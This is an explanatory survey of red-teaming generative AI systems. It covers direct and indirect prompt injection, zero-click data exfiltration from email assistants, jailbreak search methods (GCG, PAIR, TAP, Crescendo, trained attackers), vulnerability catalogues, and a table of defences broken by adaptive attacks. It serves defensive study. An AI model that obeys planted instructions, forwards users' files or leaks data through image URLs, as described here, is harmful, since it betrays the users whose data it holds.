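# Security testing of generative AI systems: methods, datasets and tools

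## What a security test of a generative AI system consists of

A security test of a generative AI system is a deliberate attack on the system, with its owner's consent, to find out whether an outsider could make it follow planted instructions, leak data or misuse its tools. Practitioners also call this red teaming. Most tests target large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, and the applications that companies build around them, such as chatbots, search assistants and coding tools. Many of these applications are now agents, in which the model acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. A successful attack on a chatbot may produce an embarrassing reply, while an attack on an agent can move money or send out files.

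### What the application is made of

A company's email assistant, for example, is built around a language model, usually one that another firm trained. The assistant's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The user then types a request, such as one for a summary of the morning's mail. To answer it, the application fetches documents (here the messages in the inbox, and perhaps files from a shared drive) and adds their text to what the model reads. The model can also use tools by writing a command, for example to search the drive or send a message. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result to the model as text.

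All of this reaches the model in one stream. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers label the sections of the stream and train models to give some of them priority. This makes attacks harder, but in his account the underlying technology still does not distinguish data from instructions.

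The weakness got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to ignore the translation task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a long warning about such tricks to the instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, explained that this mattered in practice because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever text a user supplied. He called the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form field and the database executes them.

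### The main kinds of attack and failure

In a direct prompt injection, the user's own input overrides the developer's instructions. For example, an employee might get the email assistant to ignore a rule that limits it to work correspondence. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, one of the early studies of such attacks, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) examined goal hijacking, which makes the model perform a task the attacker chooses, and prompt leaking, which makes it print its own system prompt. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they attacked the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 by placing hostile text in the field meant for user input. Simple handwritten inputs were enough, and Perez and Ribeiro concluded that attackers with little skill could carry out these attacks.

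In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not have to be a user of the system and instead plants instructions in something it will read later. For example, a stranger's message might get an email assistant to forward a private file. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page in the browser's sidebar. They also attacked code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4. They were worried about email because an attacker can send a message straight to the victim's assistant instead of waiting for it to find a web page with planted instructions, and because an assistant that both reads and sends mail could spread those instructions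 to others like a computer worm.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, for example a fraudulent letter that the user requests as a prop for a novel. Data leakage is the disclosure of training data, the system prompt, retrieved documents or user data to someone not entitled to see it. NIST describes applications meant to summarize a database in general terms that may reproduce its rows word for word if a user simply asks for them. Injection is one way to cause leakage, so the forwarded file counts as both.

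Unsafe handling of output is a fault in the software around the model. Suppose the email assistant displays its summaries in a window that loads pictures automatically. A planted instruction can make the model write a picture address that contains confidential text. When the window tries to load the picture, it sends that text to the attacker's server. In practice, attackers combine improper output handling with prompt injection. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of a widely used ranking by OWASP, a group that catalogues software weaknesses, places prompt injection first and improper output handling last.

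Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail, chats and files, is a real example of this combination. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three ways an email could make Copilot leak data without the victim clicking anything. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the email sits unopened until the user makes an ordinary request and Copilot retrieves it. The data then leaves through an image URL, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed all three paths between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no criminal use. Criminals are trying something similar, though. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human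 users.

### How this differs from other kinds of testing

Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their networks and websites. A flaw in a website usually behaves the same way each time someone triggers it, but a language model often responds differently to the same input, because most applications let it draw each token at random from the likely candidates. Perez and Ribeiro named GPT-3's "stochastic nature" as something an attacker can exploit. If a planted email works on 2% of tries, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly see it fail, while an attacker who sends it a hundred times has about an 87% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent. Testers therefore repeat their attacks, because one failed attempt is weak evidence of safety.

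Prompt injection is also harder to repair than SQL injection. A website can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the text can never run as a command. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but not this one. He hoped that year for an equivalent of parameterised queries in language models, but by April 2023 he judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and he advises developers to limit the damage instead, for example by giving an assistant no access to privileged tools while it processes mail from strangers. ReLeak fits his view. Microsoft closed three exits, but the paths had appeared about a year after EchoLeak, an earlier zero-click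 leak in the same product. A finding in such a test therefore often leads to a redesign that reduces the risk, rather than the complete fix a penetration tester would expect.

Security testing also differs from checking whether a model gives harmful answers, though people confuse the two. They overlap in jailbreaks, but the victim is usually different. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a jailbreaker as a user working against the model's designer, usually to obtain content harmful to the public. In a prompt injection, an attacker works against the user, whose files or money are at risk. The text the attacker plants doesn't have to be offensive. Forwarding files is part of an email assistant's job, so a model that refuses every request for dangerous information may still forward a user's file to a thief.

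Whether the act is wrong depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user wanted a summary of the document and the agent sends the report, the injection has succeeded, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, sending the report is part of its job.

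### The five parts of a test

Every test has a target, a threat model, an attack, a harness and a judge, even if the testers have not written all of them down.

The target is the model, application or agent under attack. Testers who send hostile text only to the email assistant's bare model will learn about the model but not about the mailbox permissions, the filters or the window that displays the answer. The same model in a plain document summariser could not forward a file, because it would have no tool for sending. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may also store a rule planted by an attacker and act on it in a later session.

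A threat model describes what the attacker controls, knows and wants. In NIST's vocabulary, an attacker may control training data, the model itself, the queries sent to it, or resources it reads while running. The attacker may want to disrupt the service, corrupt its work, extract private information or get around restrictions on its use. The outsider in the email example controls one resource, the text of a single incoming message. He knows the victim's address and perhaps which assistant the company uses, and he wants one private file.

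The attack consists of the planted text and its position in the message. The text can be visible or hidden in parts of the message that a mail program does not display, and an attacker can also split it across two messages that look harmless separately. Testers write these texts by hand, take them from collections or have a program generate them.

The harness is the software that runs the test. It fills a dummy mailbox with ordinary messages and the planted one, submits the user's request for a summary and records every tool call the assistant makes. It then restores the mailbox and repeats the test, because of the randomness described above. With a dummy mailbox, no real files are at risk.

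The last part is the judge, which is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. A simple rule is enough here. The attack succeeded if the assistant called its sending tool with the private file and the outsider's address. Judging by the assistant's reply would be unreliable, because the reply may say a message was sent when it wasn't, or summarize the morning's mail correctly without mentioning that the file was sent.

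*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which all five parts of a test are easy to see. The targets were 13 models acting as agents, including models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a fake marketing message and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harness supplied a prepared conversation with a slot for the attack text and gave the agent one turn, in which it could call tools several times. A program then compared the tool calls with the forbidden action. In most scenarios, a second judge, a prompted model, scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the manipulation, and the attack had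 to score above 7 on each. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the attacker knows, and what a result then means

Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker can use the system but knows little or nothing else about it. NIST calls anything in between gray-box, such as an attack by someone who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters, the numbers set in training. With white-box access to the email assistant's model, a tester can calculate how each change to the planted message shifts the probability of the forwarding command. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access further. A black-box tester may still see the model's scores for each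 possible next token, and can use them to tell whether a new wording comes closer to producing the command. Often the tester sees only the finished text. A real outsider may see even less, because the assistant's reply goes to the victim and the attacker learns only whether the file arrives.

Testers nonetheless use white-box access when they can, to find out how the system holds up in the worst case. A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider without that access could find it. A successful black-box attack is therefore more alarming, while a failed one is less reassuring than the failure of a long white-box effort.

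The result of a test also depends on whether the attacker knows the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that emphasise the user's request over untrusted text, one of which repeats the request after that text. A fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but when the researchers searched for wordings that worked against each defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. The 1% rate therefore applied only to attackers who do not adapt, and a company that took it as the risk from a determined attacker would have greatly underestimated that risk.

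The competition's figures also need careful interpretation. Participants saw the whole prepared conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including its arguments. A real outsider would first have to discover these details, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. However, the percentages average over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker might succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time. NIST warns more generally that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, more resources or better luck would find.

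Smaller assumptions can matter just as much. If the email assistant restricts which actions messages from outside the company can trigger, a test with an outside sender may find nothing, while the same text sent from a colleague's hijacked account succeeds. The choice of user request can also hide an attack. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice containing a planted instruction to send the invoice to the attacker, but only if the user asks to pay it. A test in which the user only asks for a summary would miss this attack.

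## How vulnerabilities, datasets and tools are catalogued

Testers use public catalogues of risks and attacks to plan their tests and label what they find. OWASP's two lists rank the risks an application runs, and MITRE ATLAS describes what attackers do at each step of an attack. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and controls, and the AVID database collects records of individual failures. Other collections hold runnable tests, test results or research papers.

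### The OWASP lists

OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. Each entry in the LLM list explains the risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends defences. Security teams use this list as a checklist for threat modelling and red teaming, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

The current edition is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which came out in August. It kept the ten categories of the 2025 edition but changed the ranking of eight. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, even though its scope grew. OWASP also renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and widened it to cover tool descriptions, retrieved policy text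 and anything else the model reads but the user doesn't see.

The bigger change was in the method. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this time the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, as the security firm ReversingLabs reports, and built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Ranked on the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten.

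OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the low incident count to teams working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. A victim may never notice that an assistant forwarded a file, and a company that finds such a flaw in its own private assistant has little reason to publish it. Invicti goes too far in reading the low count as a sign that the defences work. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data, and finished seventh.

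The list for agents is newer. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its first edition in December 2025, after more than a year of work and with input from over 100 contributors. The LLM list covers models used as components of applications, while the agentic list covers models that act, have tools and may keep memories between sessions. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) names agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02) and abuse of identity and privileges (ASI03) among the agentic entries. Some other entries make little sense for a plain chatbot, such as insecure communication between agents (ASI07) (FINOS, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

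### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is an attacker's intermediate goal, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting stolen data out), and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics. One of them, lateral movement, was added in October 2025 and covers moving from one compromised system to others.

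ATLAS has grown quickly. The September 2025 edition had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, or 112 in all, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The training company EC-Council has since given a figure of 170, probably including sub-techniques. Much of the new material concerns agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a joint project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a test report that cites it should give the edition.

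Since September 2025, each technique in MITRE ATLAS has also had a maturity label. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. The labels help testers decide what to try first, but they can be out of date, so a low label is a poor reason to skip a test. For example, ATLAS still labels system prompt extraction as feasible, although a student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to print its system prompt in February 2023.

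### NIST's taxonomy and AVID

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on generative AI first by the four attacker objectives described earlier, then by the capability the attacker needs, such as control of a document the model will read. The same technique can therefore appear under several objectives. An indirect injection counts as an attack on availability if it makes the model perform a time-consuming task, on integrity if it falsifies a summary, and on privacy if it leaks a file.

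The current edition dates from March 2025 and replaced one from January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats*. It added a section on agents and an index with an identifier for each attack. NIST planned to update the taxonomy annually, according to a notice reposted on an Auburn University mailing list, but in early December 2026 the official web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues still showed the March 2025 edition. The web page also carried a June 2025 notice about an error on the first page of the index, to be fixed in a later edition. Identifiers copied from there should be checked against the chapters. The section on agents is only two paragraphs long, so ATLAS is now the better reference for agents.

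The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, maintains the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a collection of records about failures in particular models and products. A report describes one observed failure and the evidence for it, and a vulnerability entry can draw on several reports of the same weakness. AVID sorts its records by effect (security, ethics or performance) and by the stage of development at which the problem arises. It has no annual ranking and changes as people add records.

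AVID's closest equivalent in ordinary software security is CVE, the standard public register of product flaws. Some AI flaws also get CVE numbers. *OWASP ASI01* (Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey) lists EchoLeak, a zero-click leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

### One attack in five catalogues

The email attack, in which a stranger's message makes an assistant forward a private file, has a place in every one of these schemes.

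| Catalogue | What it sorts | Where the email attack belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Risks to an application | LLM01 prompt injection, LLM02 sensitive information disclosure, LLM03 excessive agency |
| OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Risks of agents | ASI01 agent goal hijack, ASI02 tool misuse |
| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | Attackers' techniques | AML.T0093 prompt infiltration, AML.T0051.001 indirect injection, AML.T0085.001 data collection through agent tools, AML.T0086 exfiltration through agent tools |
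| NIST taxonomy, March 2025 | Attackers' objectives and capabilities | Privacy compromise through control of a resource: NISTAML.015 indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.039 compromising connected resources |
| AVID | Recorded failures | A report on the product in question, with a security effect |

The OWASP, ATLAS and NIST schemes all have a category for the model following the planted text, but they divide the rest of the attack differently. OWASP's LLM list splits it into weaknesses that need different repairs. LLM01 calls for better filtering of incoming mail, and LLM03 for removing the assistant's ability to write to strangers, which would stop the leak even if the injection worked. ATLAS follows the attack in time, from when the message arrives to when the file leaves, which helps a tester find the step at which a defence should have caught it. NIST's scheme requires the fewest decisions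 here, because Vassilev and colleagues use almost this attack as their example of NISTAML.039.

A small change to an attack can change its category in some schemes but not in others. In the public competition described earlier, attackers tried to make an assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary. That attack is still LLM01 and ASI01, but under NIST's scheme it is an attack on integrity instead of privacy. If the private text leaves in the URL of an image that the mail client loads automatically, OWASP's LLM10, improper output handling, also applies, and ATLAS's category for exfiltration through an agent's tools no longer fits.

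Two careful testers may label the same attack differently. ATLAS has a separate sub-technique, AML.T0051.002, for injections triggered by a user's action or an event. A user who asks for a summary of the morning's mail arguably triggers the injection in the email attack, so this label is as defensible as AML.T0051.001.

Companies use more than one scheme, so an appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and names the version of each. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has also announced a guide that links its material to established security and compliance frameworks. These mappings help a company translate a finding from one scheme to another, but they don't provide tests for any of the categories.

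### Collections of tests, results and papers

Practitioners can find runnable tests in registries. Inspect Evals is a public repository of evaluations for Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. Each entry contains the code that loads the tasks, runs a model on them and scores the results, so a tester can run it on another model without rebuilding it from the paper. One entry is AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which agents encounter planted instructions. Registries make results easier to compare, but they contain only the tests that people have contributed, and a simulated workplace won't have the same permissions as a particular company's assistant.

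Few registries connect their tests to the catalogues. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has a section of its website meant to link frameworks to evaluations that a system can pass or fail. Its entry for ATLAS, *MITRE / ATLAS*, gives the number of techniques (84) and sub-techniques (56) in version 5.4.0 but provides no evaluations for them.

Public databases of benchmark results, such as the one run by the research group Epoch AI, list many models' scores side by side, mostly for abilities such as mathematics and programming. Security scores are harder to reuse because they depend on the attacks, tools and defences in each test, and a percentage in a database leaves out most of this information.

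Curated reading lists are the least formal kind of collection. Their editors choose papers and guides by hand and often tag them with catalogue headings. One online list on LLM security tags its entry for the agentic top ten (OWASP, 2025) with AGT01 to AGT10, but OWASP's own identifiers are ASI01 to ASI10, so a reader who searches for the official identifiers could miss the entry.

Systematic reviews are meant to depend less on an editor's taste. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) examined research on automated red teaming and compiled an inventory of datasets and benchmarks from 2022 to 2025. It followed PRISMA, a reporting standard that asks reviewers to state how many papers they found, screened, excluded and kept. This makes the selection traceable but doesn't guarantee a good search. The search evidently picked up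 a good deal of general machine learning research. The most prominent datasets were CIFAR, MNIST and ImageNet, which researchers use to train and test image classifiers and which, as the reviewers acknowledge, have no direct connection with red teaming.

Red-teaming benchmarks, by contrast, were rarely mentioned. The reviewers name five: JailBench, HarmBench, CySecBench, SafetyBench and S-Eval. All five mainly test how a model answers questions or requests, and none gives an agent a mailbox and tools. A tester choosing from these five would therefore find no dataset for the email attack, although Vassilev and colleagues had already listed AgentDojo in 2025. Srivastava and colleagues also note that most testing is in English. JailBench, which is in Chinese, exposed weaknesses that English datasets had missed.

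Many prompt injection benchmarks and defences also do not account for tasks in which the agent must legitimately act on what it reads, such as paying the invoices in a mailbox or following the steps in a setup guide. Without such tasks, a defence can score well by making the agent disregard everything it finds in a document, even though the agent could then not pay the invoices. A defence's benchmark score therefore means little unless some tasks require the agent to use instructions or facts it finds while working. When researchers tested representative defences on tasks of this kind in 2026, no single approach combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

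### What a catalogue tag on a test proves

A tag is a label that a test's author attaches to the test. A test that plants a forwarding instruction in an email might be tagged LLM01 and AML.T0051.001, and the scanner garak tags its attacks similarly. After a run, software can group the results by tag and print one line for each OWASP heading. Managers like such reports because they can see at once which risks the team has tested.

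OWASP numbers its LLM vulnerability categories by rank, so a number's meaning can change between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption, the runaway use of costly computation, in the 2026 edition. A tool that still uses 2025 tags may therefore report a pass for LLM06 without having tested for unbounded consumption. Tags need to include the year, as in LLM06:2025.

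The headings are also very broad. Suppose a team runs one test for each of the ten entries in the LLM list. For prompt injection (LLM01), a tester types an instruction into the chat window that contradicts the system prompt. The assistant refuses, and the report shows a pass. But LLM01 also covers instructions in emails, images, audio and notes that the assistant saved in an earlier session, none of which the team tested. Because the model's responses vary, a single refusal is weak evidence even for instructions typed into the chat window.

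Some entries require tests other than attack prompts. To assess the supply chain, a team has to examine where the model and its components came from. Misinformation can mislead users even without an attacker, so testers need questions with known answers.

MITRE's experience with ATT&CK supports this caution. Defenders have long tagged their detection rules with ATT&CK techniques and treated a filled-in chart as a sign of good protection. A study summarised in MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and found that the tags alone did not show the depth or quality of detection. The study concerned ordinary computers, but tags on AI tests have the same limitation because they identify what was tested but not how hard the testers tried. A report would be more informative if it listed, under each heading, the entry points the team attacked, the tools the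 assistant had, the number of attempts and whether the attacks adapted to the defences.

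## How attacks are produced, from fixed lists to trained attackers

Attack text can come from a published list, a program that disguises or searches for wordings, a model trained to attack, or a person. Blocking an attack from an old list is much weaker evidence of security than withstanding a long search. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a small classifier that deletes suspicious sentences before an agent reads them. The fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo, the simulated workplace mentioned earlier, never got past it. After six rounds of automatic rewriting, attacks succeeded in 28% of cases against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

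### Fixed lists

Attacking from a fixed list requires the fewest resources. The tester starts with attack texts that other people wrote or collected and, for an injection test, a goal such as forwarding a file. The harness inserts any goal into each text and submits the texts one at a time. The tester only needs to be able to submit input, and each attempt takes one run of the target. Because the texts never change, a developer can rerun the same list after every update to check whether an old weakness has returned.

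Fixed lists go out of date quickly, though. Nasr and colleagues point out that the texts in public collections worked against earlier models when they were published. Developers can read those collections and train on them. The result also depends on which texts are on the list. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried five fixed attacks on 420 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. One target was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions failed all 420 times, so a tester who used only that text would have judged the model immune. But a text that imitates the hidden formatting between messages in a chat succeeded 33% of the time.

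A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence under test. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, it succeeded in 0.3% of cases, so any defence added to that model would have appeared highly effective.

### Transformations

A transformation changes the form of an attack but keeps its meaning. A small program can encode the text in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, or swap letters for digits and look-alike characters. A translation program can translate it into another language. These changes can get an attack past a filter that interprets the text differently from the model. For example, a filter trained on plain English may not recognise an encoded instruction that a large model can decode. Translation can also work against the model itself if its developer did most of the safety training in a few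 major languages.

The tester needs no more access than for a fixed list, and the conversion takes almost no effort. However, testing 200 attacks in ten forms takes 2,000 runs. Some failures are also misleading, because a weak model may do nothing simply because it couldn't decode the text, and its report will look the same as that of a model that understood the instruction and ignored it.

Transformations can also be steps in a larger search. The search program that Nasr and colleagues built tried Base64, Unicode tricks and other encodings without the researchers suggesting them.

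### The four-step loop of an adaptive attack

The remaining methods use the result of one attempt to improve the next. Nasr and colleagues describe them as one loop with four steps: propose, score, select and update. Suppose a tester wants an email assistant to forward a private file. The attacker, which may be a program or a person, proposes several versions of the planted message. It runs the assistant on each version and scores how close the assistant came to forwarding the file. It then selects the most promising versions and updates its stock of attempts, or its way of writing them, before the next round.

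Scoring is the hardest step to get right. If the score is only success or failure and every version fails, the attacker can't tell which ones came close, and the search becomes little better than guessing. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues had a second model read the target's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

With a finer score, the attacker may learn to raise the score without achieving the goal. In one experiment, the attacker had to make the target print a term of the attacker's choosing. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo the string. This earned a high score but showed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

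### Gradient search

Gradient search needs white-box access. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Its inputs are the model's parameters, a request the model would normally refuse, and the beginning of the reply the attacker wants. GCG adds a short suffix to the request and searches for the suffix that makes this reply most probable. In symbols, it minimises the loss

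L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where x is the request, s the suffix and y the desired reply.

In each round, the program uses the gradient to estimate how replacing each token in the suffix would change the loss. These estimates are often wrong, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore uses them only to shortlist replacements. It then builds several hundred candidate suffixes, each with one replacement, calculates their actual losses and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, a suffix of 20 tokens usually takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries.

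A tester who attacks a closed model can run GCG on an open one and hope that the suffix also works on the closed one. Agents create a further difficulty because, as He and colleagues explain, they alternate between writing text and calling tools, and no gradient can pass through a tool call. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) nevertheless adapted GCG and a black-box method called TAP to AgentDojo. They used open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, which provide the gradients GCG needs, and added GPT-5 as a black-box target. According to Ma and colleagues, the black-box search did better than GCG. Nasr and colleagues also call current gradient attacks unreliable and used GCG against only one of the twelve defences they tested.

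### Attacker models that revise their attempts

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, uses a second language model as the attacker. Given the goal in plain words, this model writes an attack, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker model then tries again, using the earlier attack, response and score. The tester needs only black-box access to the target. The paper's title gives the number of queries for a jailbreak as twenty, about one ten-thousandth of GCG's total, although each GCG query takes less compute because the target doesn't have to write out a full reply.

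PAIR follows one line of revisions at a time and can get stuck on a poor idea. TAP, short for "tree of attacks with pruning", writes several revisions of each attempt, discards those that have drifted from the goal before running them, and continues only from the highest-scoring attempts. In tests by He and colleagues, TAP grew three five-level trees per task, each from a different starting point. It wrote three revisions of each surviving attack and kept at most eight attacks at each level of a tree, for a total of about 250 attempts per task across the three trees.

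He and colleagues compared TAP with a genetic search, in which a model keeps a varied population of attacks and writes new ones by altering a parent with ideas from the others. The genetic search had almost the same budget as TAP, with 31 generations of eight attacks. On 40 tasks, TAP hijacked an undefended GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in 50% of cases, and the genetic search did so in 92.5%. A report that gives only "250 adaptive attempts per task" is therefore incomplete, because the search method also affects the success rate. The attacker model matters too. He and colleagues used a small Qwen model with its refusals removed, because a model with ordinary safety training often declines to write injections.

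Crescendo, a method from researchers at Microsoft, spreads a jailbreak over a conversation. The attacker model begins with a harmless question about the topic and builds each later message on the target's replies, so that no single message looks alarming. If the target refuses, the automated version goes back a step and rephrases. Because each attempt takes several turns and the target has to keep the earlier turns in context, Crescendo suits chatbots better than it suits the email attack, where the target usually processes the planted message only once. PyRIT, Microsoft's testing tool, includes ready-made versions of several of these methods.

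### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each task because the attacker model's parameters never change. Reinforcement learning updates those parameters, so success on one task makes the model a better attacker on the next. To train an attacker this way, the tester needs many practice tasks, a target that can be run thousands of times, an automatic judge, and an attacker model whose parameters the tester can modify. The tester does not need access to the target's internals.

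Two published tools of this kind are RL-Hammer, from Wen and colleagues in 2025, and PISmith, which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, introduced after finding that versions of PAIR and TAP adapted for prompt injection often performed poorly. Both use a training method called GRPO. For each goal, the attacker model writes a group of attacks. An attack earns a reward r of 1 if the target carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then calculates an advantage,

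A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

If two attacks in a group of 16 succeed, μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. Each success then has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure one of about −0.4, so the rare successes strongly influence training. If all 16 fail, as often happens against a well-defended target, the rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing. To counter this, PISmith encourages more varied wording while successes are rare and gives those successes extra weight.

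Training an attacker model takes many attempts. In He and colleagues' setup, RL-Hammer made about 32,000 and PISmith about 16,000. Once trained, the model can write attacks for new tasks without a separate search for each one, so developers who need thousands of examples tend to prefer this method.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack the agent in the company's Atlas browser. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft several times before settling on a final version. In one example, it planted an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

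OpenAI's trained attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which an outside criminal can't do. OpenAI presents this access as a deliberate head start in finding attacks before criminals do. The company reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming and could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

### People

People carry out the same four steps by reading, guessing and rewriting. They need a description of the goal and a way to submit attempts, and they can notice oddities in the target that no scoring rule covers. This approach mainly requires time and prize money. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so participants could raise their scores by shortening an attack that already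 worked. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

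In one scenario of the competition, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, but 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter from Meta. The attackers' skill and persistence probably differed between the two sets of submissions, and some participants may have reused what they had learned on the undefended version. The filter itself is unlikely to have helped them. NIST values public competitions because participants invent new attacks under pressure. Competitions work well for that purpose, but their success rates per submission are much less useful for comparing defences.

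### A test of twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used these methods in October 2025 to test twelve defences, most of which had been published with near-zero attack success rates. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to break it. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten deal with prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
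|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective text to the prompt | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Success in every case tested |
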